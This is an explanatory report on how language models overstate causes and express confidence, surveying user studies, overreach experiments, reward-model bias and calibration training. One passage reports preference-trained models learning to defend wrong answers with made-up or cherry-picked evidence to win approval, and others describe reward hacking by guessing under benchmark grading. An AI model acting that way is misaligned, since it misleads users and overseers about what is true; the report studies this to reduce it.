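Separate confidence labels seem to affect readers less than wording does. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some screenshots carried a label such as "high confidence", a percentage, source icons, or a sentence about how far sources agreed. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer affected their trust. The effects may have been so small because people saw only one screenshot and had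 nothing to decide.

In interviews, eight users disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some thought "85% confidence" was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source, and one thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. In a causal answer, readers could also mistake "70% confidence that interest rates caused the fall" for "interest rates caused 70% of the fall".

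Asking the user a question first can also make them check the answer less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people made everyday choices, such as which flat to rent. Those who first answered two clarifying questions spent less time checking the response and accepted more faulty responses unchanged. This is another reason for an assistant to ask what a why-question means only when the answer depends on the meaning.

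### The appeal of a simple story

Readers' preferences can also distort how likely an explanation seems. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2007), people diagnosed an alien with two symptoms. The alien could have one disease that explained both symptoms or two diseases that each explained one. When given no other information, people preferred the single disease, which is often a sensible choice.

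They also tended to prefer the single disease when the evidence favoured the other two together. Suppose 1% of aliens have the disease that causes both symptoms, while 20% have each of the other two, independently of one another. Then 4% have both of the others, so the pair is four times as likely as the single disease. Lombrozo found that people favoured the pair only when it was disproportionately more likely. Some of those who chose an unlikely single disease later overestimated how common it was. But people stopped preferring the single disease when they had unambiguous information that the pair was more probable.

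An assistant that has good evidence for several causes should say explicitly that they are more likely than the popular single cause. For the Iberian power cut, it should say that a set of faults in voltage control is a more likely explanation than a cyberattack. If it only lists the faults, readers have to compare the two explanations themselves, and many will get it wrong.

People don't always prefer the simplest explanation, however. Zemla and colleagues (2017) collected everyday explanations from the internet, many from a forum where users ask for simple answers to hard questions. People rated explanations with more causes as better, perhaps because enough causes make an outcome seem inevitable. Both preferences can mislead readers into thinking a single cause is too likely because it is neat, or into finding five causes convincing because together they seem to rule out chance.

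### From facts to causes

The experiments on hedging had to use questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have judged whether people were right to rely on the AI's answers. Questions about why a market fell or a war began may have no known answer. A paragraph explaining such an event also mixes claims that deserve different levels of confidence, whereas the AI in these experiments gave one answer with one hedge.

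Some findings should still apply to explanations of complex events, because they don't seem to depend on the topic. Readers notice hedges, disagree about what they mean, and take length and fluency as signs of accuracy. The sizes of these effects probably do vary by topic. People were warier of the drug dose than of the plant advice, and they may react differently to a claim about a war they already have a view on.

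In a set of experiments, Adams and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge how strongly headlines claimed that one thing caused another. People rated "makes" and "increases" as the strongest claims and "can cause" as weaker. They didn't consistently distinguish "might cause" from "linked to" or "associated with", though the last two needn't imply a cause. Many readers will therefore take "the fall was linked to the jobs report" as a causal claim, even if the assistant chose those words to avoid making one. The assistant should instead write "Shares fell after the jobs report, but it isn't clear that the report was the reason."

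### Putting the doubt in the right place

The assistant should attach each hedge to the claim that is in doubt and state settled facts plainly. "The river may have flooded the town because of heavy rain" could cast doubt on the flood, the rain or the connection between them. "Heavy rain fell overnight and the river flooded the town. The rain was probably the main cause" leaves only the main cause uncertain. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed similarly suggested that a chatbot mark the parts of an answer that need checking.

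Doubt about whether something contributed to an event also differs from doubt about how much it contributed. "A blocked drain may have made the flood worse" expresses the first kind of doubt, and "a blocked drain made the flood worse, but nobody knows by how much" expresses the second. If the assistant writes "may have" in both cases, readers can't tell when the drain is known to have made the flood worse.

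A hedge is much more useful with a reason. An assistant that says a power outage was "probably a branch" gives the reader its level of confidence. Adding "though crews haven't reached the line yet" also explains why that confidence isn't higher and when it might change. Giving a reason also makes a hedge harder to fake, since an assistant that can't explain its doubt may be hedging out of habit.

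Research on advice favours numbers over vague words, but a number deserves the extra trust only if evidence or calculation supports it. Climate scientists can support "five times more likely" with simulations and records. An assistant can justify "about 80%" if it has added up reasonable chances for the possible causes, and it should say what the figure refers to, as in "There is about an 80% chance that equipment failed." It has no such basis for most wars and market falls, so "probably" is more honest there than "73%".

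Like Robinhood's warning, a disclaimer under every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes", doesn't show which explanations to doubt. Users may also learn to skip it and then miss a hedge that matters.

Here is an over-hedged answer to "Why did the Colgan Air plane crash near Buffalo in 2009?":

> It appears that the crash may have been due to a number of possible factors, potentially including ice, pilot error and airline procedures. Aviation accidents are complex, and experts may have different views, so it is difficult to say for certain what happened. As an AI, I can make mistakes, so please check this information.

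It contains hardly any false statements, yet a reader would come away thinking that the cause is unknown and that ice is as good a candidate as any. A better version keeps only the doubt that investigators had:

> The captain responded wrongly to a warning that the plane was close to stalling, and it crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. US investigators called his response the probable cause. The crew had also failed to watch their speed. Ice on the wings had little effect. Both pilots were probably tired, but investigators couldn't determine how much that contributed.

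The word "probable" in the second sentence is part of the investigators' official term, not a hedge. The only hedges are in the last sentence, which says that the pilots were likely tired and that the effect of their tiredness is unknown.

The opposite mistake is common with the flash crash of 2010:

> The flash crash happened because Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, flooded the market with fake orders. This made prices collapse, high-frequency traders panicked, and the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points.

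This is a good story, with one villain and a clear chain of events. Sarao's guilty plea and the size of the fall are matters of record, and they lend credibility to the causal claims around them, which are much weaker. Adding "allegedly" or "some say" at the start wouldn't show which parts to doubt. The answer needs a different main cause:

> On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The trigger was probably a fund company's automated sale of $4.1 billion of futures contracts, in a market already nervous about Greek debt. US authorities later said that fake orders from a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed. His contribution is disputed, partly because he switched off his program about five minutes before prices hit their low.

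The new version is longer, and the research suggests that length alone will make some readers trust it more. The extra words are justified here because they give readers a sum of money, a named dispute and a time that doesn't fit the popular story, all of which they can check.

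## How language models overstate causes

Careful wording doesn't help much if no evidence supports the cause. An assistant that knows only how long someone slept might write, "Stress at work probably kept you awake." The claim is properly hedged and may even be true, but the assistant has no evidence of stress. This is causal overreach, which means claiming a cause, or a degree of confidence in it, that the available evidence doesn't support.

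Researchers have tested whether models overstate causes by giving them a fixed set of evidence, asking why something happened, and comparing the answers with what the evidence could support. Looking for false statements won't catch overstated causes.

### Explaining a bad day from phone data

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, used phone data from American college students in three existing datasets (StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience). They picked 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was unusually low for that student, then had language models explain each day from a record of that day and the two before it.

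The researchers varied how much evidence they gave the models. The smallest set covered only activity, sleep and mood. The next added signals such as phone use and calls. The largest also included context, such as term dates and locations or, in StudentLife, the student's own classes and deadlines.

They also varied the instructions. In an open prompt, they asked what may have contributed to the day and mildly reminded the model to separate observations from interpretations and avoid unwarranted certainty. In a bounded prompt, they strictly required the model to use only the listed evidence, propose no cause that the data couldn't support, treat missing data as missing, and hedge when the evidence was weak. Three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) explained every day under all six combinations, producing 14,922 explanations.

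A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each explanation by answering 16 yes-or-no questions about five kinds of overreach. The figures below are the average share of "yes" answers under the open prompt, across the three datasets. The examples are invented.

| Kind of overreach | Example | Share marked |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported cause | "The deadline kept you awake." | 0.295–0.394 |
| Too much confidence | "This was clearly a difficult day." | 0.232–0.263 |
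| Unsupported diagnosis | "You are showing signs of burnout." | 0.167–0.220 |
| Ignoring missing data | "You called nobody," when there is no call data | 0.017–0.035 |
| Wrong timing | Blaming Tuesday's mood on Wednesday's exam | Almost zero |

Unsupported causes were the largest kind of error in every dataset, with rates of 0.394 in StudentLife, 0.295 in GLOBEM and 0.325 in CollegeExperience. Three of the 16 questions were about causes, and each rate is the average share of those three that an explanation failed. The average StudentLife explanation therefore failed about 1.2 of them. The models usually described the day correctly and kept events in order, then added a reason that the data didn't contain.

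One GLOBEM record flagged a student's night of sleep as poor but listed 25.67 hours of sleep, which is impossible for a single day. GPT-5-nano described the figure as unusual for that student and suggested explanations. An assistant should check whether a number is wrong before explaining it.

Giving the models more evidence didn't reliably help. Under the open prompt, the share of all 16 questions marked stayed at about 0.17 in StudentLife regardless of how much evidence they had. It fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience, but Llama accounts for most of both falls. GPT-5-nano got slightly worse in GLOBEM, from 0.193 to 0.215. Zhu and colleagues suggest that richer data gives a model more material for a plausible story without establishing a cause. For example, a calendar can show that an essay was due, but not that the student lost sleep over it.

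The bounded prompt cut the overall score by 37% to 42%, depending on the dataset. GPT-5-nano's score fell the most, by about 60%, while Qwen's fell by only 6% to 18%. Llama's rose in a few conditions where it had started very low. Even under the strict rules, Llama once wrote that it couldn't conclusively determine why a student had been inactive, then offered interpretations anyway. It failed five of the 16 questions.

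Some of this may reflect a strict standard. Asking what "may have contributed" invites guesses, but the judge could mark down "this could reflect fatigue" even though the model had presented it as a guess. Two of the researchers rated 100 explanations themselves and agreed only 75% of the time on whether there was any overreach. The datasets don't record the true causes, so nobody knows how many of the guesses were right.

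Suppose a student asks why she slept badly on Tuesday. An answer that overreaches would be:

> You slept only four hours on Tuesday night because you were anxious about Wednesday's essay deadline.

A better answer would be:

> You slept four hours on Tuesday night, compared with your usual seven. You were using your phone until 1 a.m., and you had an essay due on Wednesday. Either could be connected with the short night, but the data doesn't show what kept you up.

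### Stronger models on real investigations

All three of those models were small. Stronger models are better at finding causes, at least in software. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that stronger models identified the cause of a fault 74% to 87% of the time, compared with 60% to 71% for weaker models. But finding a cause is a different skill from recognising when the evidence is too thin to establish one.

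*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested both skills on official investigations of transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects. A model started with a few pieces of evidence and could request more. It then either named a cause and closed the case, or left the case open and listed what was missing. In 41 of the 64 test cases, the official investigators had not determined the cause.

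Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of cases, but 91% of its answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. It closed all 23 cases it should have closed, but also 17 of the 41 it should have left open. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was more cautious. It left open 35 of those 41 cases and closed 18 of the 23. GPT-6 Sol was also the main judge of which answers overstated their evidence, so the 91% figure depends partly on how strictly it judged them.

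In one case, a small plane failed to climb and hit trees. A test after the crash showed low pressure in one cylinder, but the test was unsupervised and the maintenance records were missing. Investigators concluded that the engine had partly lost power for undetermined reasons. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, treated the test as proof of a serious engine defect and closed the case. Gemini also closed the case, even though it wrote that nobody could determine the precise mechanical reason.

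Bi and colleagues also removed the evidence that supported a conclusion. A model that relies on its evidence should then leave many more cases open than when they removed the same amount of other evidence. For Gemini, the difference was only 7 percentage points. Other items in the files may have repeated some of the missing facts, but that can't fully explain Gemini's result, because a small model trained for the task showed a difference of 26 points.

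### True statements that explain nothing

A claim and the reason given for it can both be true even when the reason doesn't explain the claim. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) tested whether models can detect this, using about 3,000 pairs of statements from school materials. In one pair, the first statement is that the cerebellum controls coordination, and the second is that the medulla, another part of the brain, controls coughing and sneezing. Both are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

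The researchers asked 21 models whether the second statement in each pair explained the first. The right answer was always "no" if either statement was false. This table shows how often five of the models were right.

| Model | Accepted real explanations | Rejected true statements that explained nothing | Rejected pairs with a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 12% | 87% | 93% |
| Phi-4-14B | 78% | 78% | 92% |
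| Gemma3-27B | 93% | 36% | 67% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 85% | 64% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 66% | 87% |

The smallest Llama model rejected nearly everything. Larger models recognised most real explanations but also accepted many false ones. They were much better at rejecting a pair of statements when one was untrue than when both were true but one didn't explain the other. Checking the facts in an answer therefore doesn't catch the mistake these models are more likely to make, which is linking true facts that aren't cause and effect. The model that linked a true report of flat trading in Ethereum to a sharp fall in a contract's price made a similar mistake.

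Liu and colleagues argue that the models mistake similarity of meaning for causation. Phi-4-14B wrongly accepted pairs with an average similarity of 0.571 and correctly rejected pairs that averaged 0.547. The gap is small, since individual pairs typically varied by about 0.08 around these averages. Pairs with a real explanation were also more similar than pairs without one, so similarity is partly useful as a clue. The evidence that models rely on it is a correlation. The questions are mostly about mathematics and science, with only 100 on history and 100 on economics, so the percentages may not apply to wars and markets.

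An answer can also repeat the outcome in place of a cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test on failures of online services, reports that models often restated the symptom from the incident summary and missed its cause. When file uploads failed, one model blamed a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database", which gives an engineer almost no information. The actual cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic between servers.

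### Causes for things that had none

If 40 of 100 patients recover after taking a pill, and 40 of 100 recover without it, those figures are no evidence that the pill works. For *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 1,000 cases like this, each a list of 20 to 100 patients. They asked three models to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (no effect) to 100 (total effectiveness). The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o-mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

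Invented names for the disease and the medicine didn't lower the ratings, so the models weren't just recalling what they had learned about real drugs. But the correct rating was at the end of the scale, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme numbers. The models tested are also old, and a current assistant could count the patients with a short program.

A model may explain an event that never happened because the question implies that it did. In *Causely* (2026), a software company's study of its own product, testers asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex for the cause of an incident that had never happened. Codex found connection errors in a log and attributed them to a program that had restarted 74 minutes earlier. This is a single case, and the company has an interest in showing such failures, but the mistake is clear. Codex treated the order of two events as proof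 that they were connected, and never established that there was an incident. Models that accepted exaggerated claims in essay questions about Polish history also failed to check the premise.

### Neat stories and one extra sentence

In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term "narrative bias" for a model's tendency to produce coherent causal stories that the evidence doesn't justify. One of their examples is a summary of a company's earnings call that presents a simple story of growth and leaves out scattered warning signs. They argue that training a model to predict the next word rewards fluent, consistent text, even when the evidence is disjointed and inconsistent.

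Alessa and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to make neutral or negative text more positive when summarizing it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer after the fact, so it doesn't reliably show how the model reached that answer. Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that such reasoning can get worse on material unlike the training data, which matters because markets keep changing.

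Each study supports part of the argument, but none shows how often models invent causes for market moves. Kong and colleagues propose a more direct test: give a system scrambled or irrelevant information and see whether it still produces a detailed causal story.

A single detail can also change the probability a model gives an outcome. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked models for the probability of outcomes such as a new company succeeding, then added one sentence of good or bad context, such as the founder having ten years of industry experience or never having run a start-up. The gap between the probabilities given with good and bad context averaged 20.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

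Some change is reasonable because experience is relevant to success, but nobody knows how much. Another test in the paper is better evidence of a fault. Five models estimated a probability several times as evidence in one direction built up, so their estimates should never have moved the other way. The estimates moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. All these questions were about outcomes, and it is only a guess that models judge causes the same way. If they do, one vivid detail in a news article could make an explanation seem much more likely than it is.

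### Where the habit may come from

Training text is probably one reason models overstate causes. People who write about why an event happened usually name a cause, and people who don't know the cause have less reason to write. Newspapers gave a cause for 83% of the large American share-price moves that Baker and colleagues studied. Some published explanations are also weak. For *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), trained annotators read 50 news articles and marked passages that could mislead readers by exploiting mental shortcuts. In 16 of the articles, they marked passages that suggested unsupported links between events. The articles came from a collection made for research on persuasion, so the share in ordinary news may be lower.

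A model trained to imitate such text could easily learn to answer every "why" question with a cause. This is still a conjecture, since none of these studies trained a model on text with fewer explanations to see whether it overstated causes less. Training that rewards confident answers may also contribute.

There is better evidence that familiar associations can override the information in a question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its settings. Many errors remained even when the model answered correctly about the relevant facts separately. Similarly, when someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to get there too.

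Hu and colleagues also prove, roughly, that a model will favour the familiar answer if the association behind it is common enough in the training text. But the proof assumes that the question doesn't change how plausible the model rates one candidate relative to the other. The result therefore describes what happens when a model ignores the decisive evidence, but doesn't show how often this happens.

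Suppose, with invented numbers, that training text about the 2010 flash crash blames Navinder Sarao nine times for every time it blames the large automated sale. A model that went only by frequency would favour Sarao by nine to one. Now suppose the evidence is 20 times more probable if the sale caused the crash than if Sarao did. Bayes' rule then turns those odds into about two to one for the sale. Even that calculation starts from the wrong odds, because how often people repeat an explanation doesn't measure how likely it is to be true.

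Tests of causal reasoning are consistent with this. *Caliper* (2026) found that models did better on causal questions with familiar terms such as "smoking" than on questions with nonsense words. With nonsense words, two of the five models gave almost the same answer every time, and the other three scored near chance. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compared models' internal activity with their answers. The two differed most when the evidence in a question contradicted common sense. In those cases, the internal activity still matched the evidence, but the yes-or-no answer was weak or misleading.

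These experiments used short, artificial questions. They make it plausible that a model would repeat the best-known story about a war or a crash even when better evidence contradicts it, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Signs of overreach in a draft answer

An assistant can check each causal sentence in its draft for the signs below. The examples are invented.

| Sign | Example |
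|---|---|
| A cause with no evidence attached | "Ageing equipment caused the power cut." |
| A cause that would explain the opposite outcome equally well | "Turnout fell because voters were angry with the government." |
| Sequence offered as proof | "The bridge closed in March and the shop failed in April, so the closure ruined it." |
| The outcome repeated as its own cause | "The website went down because of a service problem." |
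| A true fact with no stated connection | "The factory burned down. It was the oldest in the county." |
| A state of mind that nobody recorded | "The minister resigned because she felt isolated." |
| Missing records treated as good news | "There are no fault reports from that night, so the signal was working." |
| A doubt that the conclusion ignores | "The records are incomplete, but the driver was clearly at fault." |
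| An explanation of something that may not have happened | "Sales fell to zero on Sunday because of the rain," when the shop is closed on Sundays |

A sentence with one of these signs may still be true. Voters may have stayed home in anger, for example, and a survey of nonvoters could show it. The assistant should look for such evidence and, if it finds none, either remove the cause or call it a guess and explain what prompted it. Changing "caused" to "may have caused" isn't enough when no evidence favors that cause over others.

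Models may also be poor at spotting such sentences. Six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, tried to find the misleading passages in Fettach and De Bie's news articles. Even after seeing ten annotated articles, the best model scored 0.22 for locating the passages, where 1 is a perfect match. The two human annotators scored 0.50 against each other. For some kinds of passage, the models often marked harmless text because it contained a negative word or cited an expert. An assistant told to "check for overreach" may therefore flag the wrong sentences. It is probably safer to have the assistant list every causal claim in its draft with the evidence for each, because claims without evidence are then easy to see.

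## Training a model to match its causal claims to its evidence

An assistant would include fewer unsupported causes in its drafts if its training hadn't rewarded them. Developers usually train a language model first to predict the next word in a large amount of text. They then have it answer questions and reinforce the answers that earn the highest rewards. These rewards usually come from human preferences or right-or-wrong grading, both of which favour confident answers.

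### How ordinary training rewards confidence

A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that reward modelling gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedged statements got negative scores, as the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes. People's own choices showed that they disliked hedges but did not favour expressions of certainty, since emphatic phrases were slightly more common in the answers they rejected.

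*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on right and wrong answers, some of which began with a hedge. An unbiased reward model should follow OpenAI's 2025 ranking, which puts plain right answers at the top and plain wrong ones at the bottom. But every reward model favoured plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the right answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested had a similar bias towards answers with a high stated confidence.

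Developers can reduce this bias. *One Bias After Another* describes a correction after which reward models favoured plain answers when they could identify the right answer and hedged ones when they couldn't. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can push training towards another, such as a bias towards long answers. It also cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on human preferences learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, which they had made up or selected to fit. People approved of the models' answers more, though the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. Answers to "why" questions consist largely of supporting evidence, so this training could easily make false explanations more persuasive.

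Right-or-wrong grading also rewards guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess sometimes scores 1 but "I don't know" never does. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of this table apply different penalties to that example's figures.

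| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older o4-mini scores higher than the newer model if only right answers count, although it was wrong almost three times as often. With any of the penalties for wrong answers in the table, both models would have scored higher by never answering.

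Benchmark scores affect training indirectly, because developers use them to decide which models and methods to keep. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed how this can discourage caution. They had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and give an answer only if the two attempts agreed. This reduced wrong answers but also removed some right ones, so Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the precaution. When they told the models in each question that not answering would earn half the credit of a right answer, the precaution raised every model's score. This scoring rule creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, and on a scale with that penalty, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

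Guessing does the most harm when a model is asked about obscure events. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for a set of facts that follows no pattern, the share a model gets wrong after next-word training alone should be at least roughly the share that appears only once in the training text. The cause of a small town's power cut, reported in a single local article, could well be such a fact.

### A reward for honest confidence

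A better reward would take into account the model's stated confidence. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the answer is known. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If a model assigns probability *q* to its answer being right, the score is (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and *q*² when it is wrong.

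Suppose the true chance that the answer is right is *p*. The average Brier score is then:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the second term. The first term reaches its minimum of zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability.

The Brier score alone doesn't reward correct answers, so a model could get a perfect score by giving obviously wrong answers with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines it with ordinary grading. The model gets 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0.

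| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 0 − 0.9² = −0.81 |
| 60% | 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 | 0 − 0.6² = −0.36 |

Stating 90% confidence instead of 60% raises the model's score by 0.15 if the answer is right and lowers it by 0.45 if the answer is wrong. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it says 60%, but only 0.27 if it says 90%. Understating confidence can lower the average score by the same amount. A model with a 90% chance of being right scores 0.81 on average if it says 90%, but 0.72 if it says 60%.

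An honest model's average reward is *p*², so it also gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If there is a 50% chance that a worn cable caused a power cut and a 20% chance that sabotage did, an honest model gets an average reward of 0.25 for naming the cable and 0.04 for naming sabotage.

The combined reward would not work with some other scoring rules. Under the logarithmic rule, a model still scores best on a given answer by stating its true confidence, but the penalties have no upper limit. When the model is honestly 50% confident, its average penalty is 0.69, which exceeds its average reward of 0.5 for being right. It would score higher, with a total of zero, by giving an answer it knew was false and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward works with the Brier score and with other rules whose penalties are limited.

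Under the combined reward, a model still never does better on average by declining to answer. An honest answer at 10% confidence gets an average reward of 0.01, while no answer gets 0. A developer who uses this reward therefore has to separately set the confidence level below which the model should say "not known".

### Training confidence and wording

Damani and colleagues used the combined reward to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each of the 20,000 training questions came with eight paragraphs of text, and a full answer needed facts from two particular paragraphs. The researchers kept both for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest. The model had to reason, answer, consider its uncertainty and state its confidence. This is similar to answering a causal question, because the right confidence depends on which evidence is missing.

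To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other questions | Calibration error on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond next-word training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
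| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error of 0.37 equals the share of questions the model got wrong, as one would expect if it almost always claimed to be certain. The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. But on unfamiliar kinds of question, the error was still 21 percentage points, and a question about the origins of a war is even less familiar.

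A model that gives well-calibrated probabilities may still use words that overstate or understate its confidence. Another group of methods is designed to match the wording of an answer to the model's consistency. The model answers the same question many times, and the share of answers that agree serves as an estimate of its internal confidence. If 18 of 20 answers name a worn cable, "very probably a worn cable" would accurately describe that confidence.

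Eikema and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers whose hedges matched this consistency. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) changed only the instructions, using system prompts written by a strong model. These prompts describe the assistant as good at judging its own certainty and give examples of hedges. On one set of factual questions, they raised GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.75, where 1 means that the wording always matches the consistency. Prompts with the examples but without the description reached 0.68 or 0.69, so the examples seem to account for most of the gain. Two existing methods for calibrating a model's confidence against the facts lowered the same model's score to 0.13 and 0.21, so a developer who has calibrated a model's confidence should check its wording separately.

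*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a model to state a numerical confidence for every sentence. Training rewards the model for giving correct answers, for matching its confidence to the consistency of its answers, and for calibrating its confidence against the facts. The model also predicts how well its stated confidences match that consistency. Among answers that match better than average, training gives up to double the weight to those where this prediction is accurate. A separate model then rewrites the numbers as hedges in natural language.

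The 2026 study compared the methods on ten sets of questions, using a refined version of the faithfulness score. The table shows the study's results for two small models before the final rewriting step.

| Method | Llama3.1-8B: faithfulness | Llama3.1-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
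| Fine-tuned hedges | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Same rewards without self-prediction | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With self-prediction | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 with MetaFaith prompts, so the trained small models described their own consistency better than these much larger models. Scoring confidence sentence by sentence also suits causal answers, because an event's date may be certain while its cause is doubtful.

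But a consistent answer can still be wrong. If a model has read many articles that blame Navinder Sarao for the flash crash, it may name him in 19 answers out of 20. A confident sentence about Sarao would then mislead the reader, even though it matched how consistently the model gave that answer. For causal claims, a developer should treat low consistency as a warning sign but shouldn't take high consistency as proof.

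These methods grade statements one at a time, but a reader forms an impression from the whole answer. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write paragraphs that help readers make calibrated forecasts. The model writes a paragraph, a simulated reader uses it to forecast the answer to a related question, and a scoring rule grades the forecast. The model gets a low reward if its paragraph makes the reader too sure of something false, whether by leaving out a hedge or by choosing one-sided facts. The trained model was better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. For a power cut, the related question might be "Did equipment fail?" If the reader forecast an 80% chance after reading the answer, and equipment had failed, the Brier score would be 0.04.

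Developers may also be able to reduce a model's overconfidence without retraining it. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, improved calibration by switching off a few attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words. They tested this only on multiple-choice questions, so its effect on written explanations is unclear.

### When a why-question has no answer key

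Most of these methods trained models on questions with short, known answers. Nobody can look up how much of the 5 November 2026 market fall the election caused, so a developer who wants to train a model on such questions needs something else to grade the answers against.

One option is to train the model on simulated events. A developer can simulate a power grid, make a branch fall on a line, and show the model only some of the logs. The developer knows the cause and can rerun the simulation without the branch, so even the but-for test has a definite answer. The developer can also delete logs until the remaining ones give no evidence about the cause. If branches cause 60% of the failures in the simulation, the model should then be exactly 60% confident that a branch caused this one, which is a more precise target than any real event could provide.

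The model may learn how the simulator works instead of how to weigh evidence. If every failure comes from one of five causes, the model has no reason to reserve any probability for an unknown cause. The developer can reduce this risk by varying the simulator and sometimes using a cause the model has never seen. A simulated war would be much less useful, because its causes would come from the developer's theory of why wars begin.

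Training on real events that an inquiry later explained avoids that problem. For example, a model could read only what was public on the evening of the Iberian power cut, state a probability for each possible cause, and be rewarded according to the final report. There is some evidence that training on investigations helps, since the small model that Bi and colleagues trained on such cases relied on the evidence much more than Gemini did.

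The main difficulty is that there are few such events, and luck can decide the reward for any one of them. Suppose the first evening's evidence justified a 20% chance that a failure of voltage control was the cause, and the report later confirms that it was. A model that gave 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64, while an overconfident model that gave 90% gets 0.01 (lower is better). Over a few dozen such events, the overconfident model would almost certainly score worse, because most explanations with a 20% chance turn out to be wrong. Over only three, it would have about a 10% chance of scoring better. If the developer trained the model repeatedly on the same few events, it would also learn to give the known outcomes a high probability, which is something like hindsight bias.

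The training set needs cases that investigators left open, because a model trained only on solved cases learns that a cause always turns up. The model may also have read the final report during its earlier training and be remembering the answer rather than weighing the evidence. Inquiries can also be incomplete, as the 2010 report on the flash crash may have been in leaving out Sarao.

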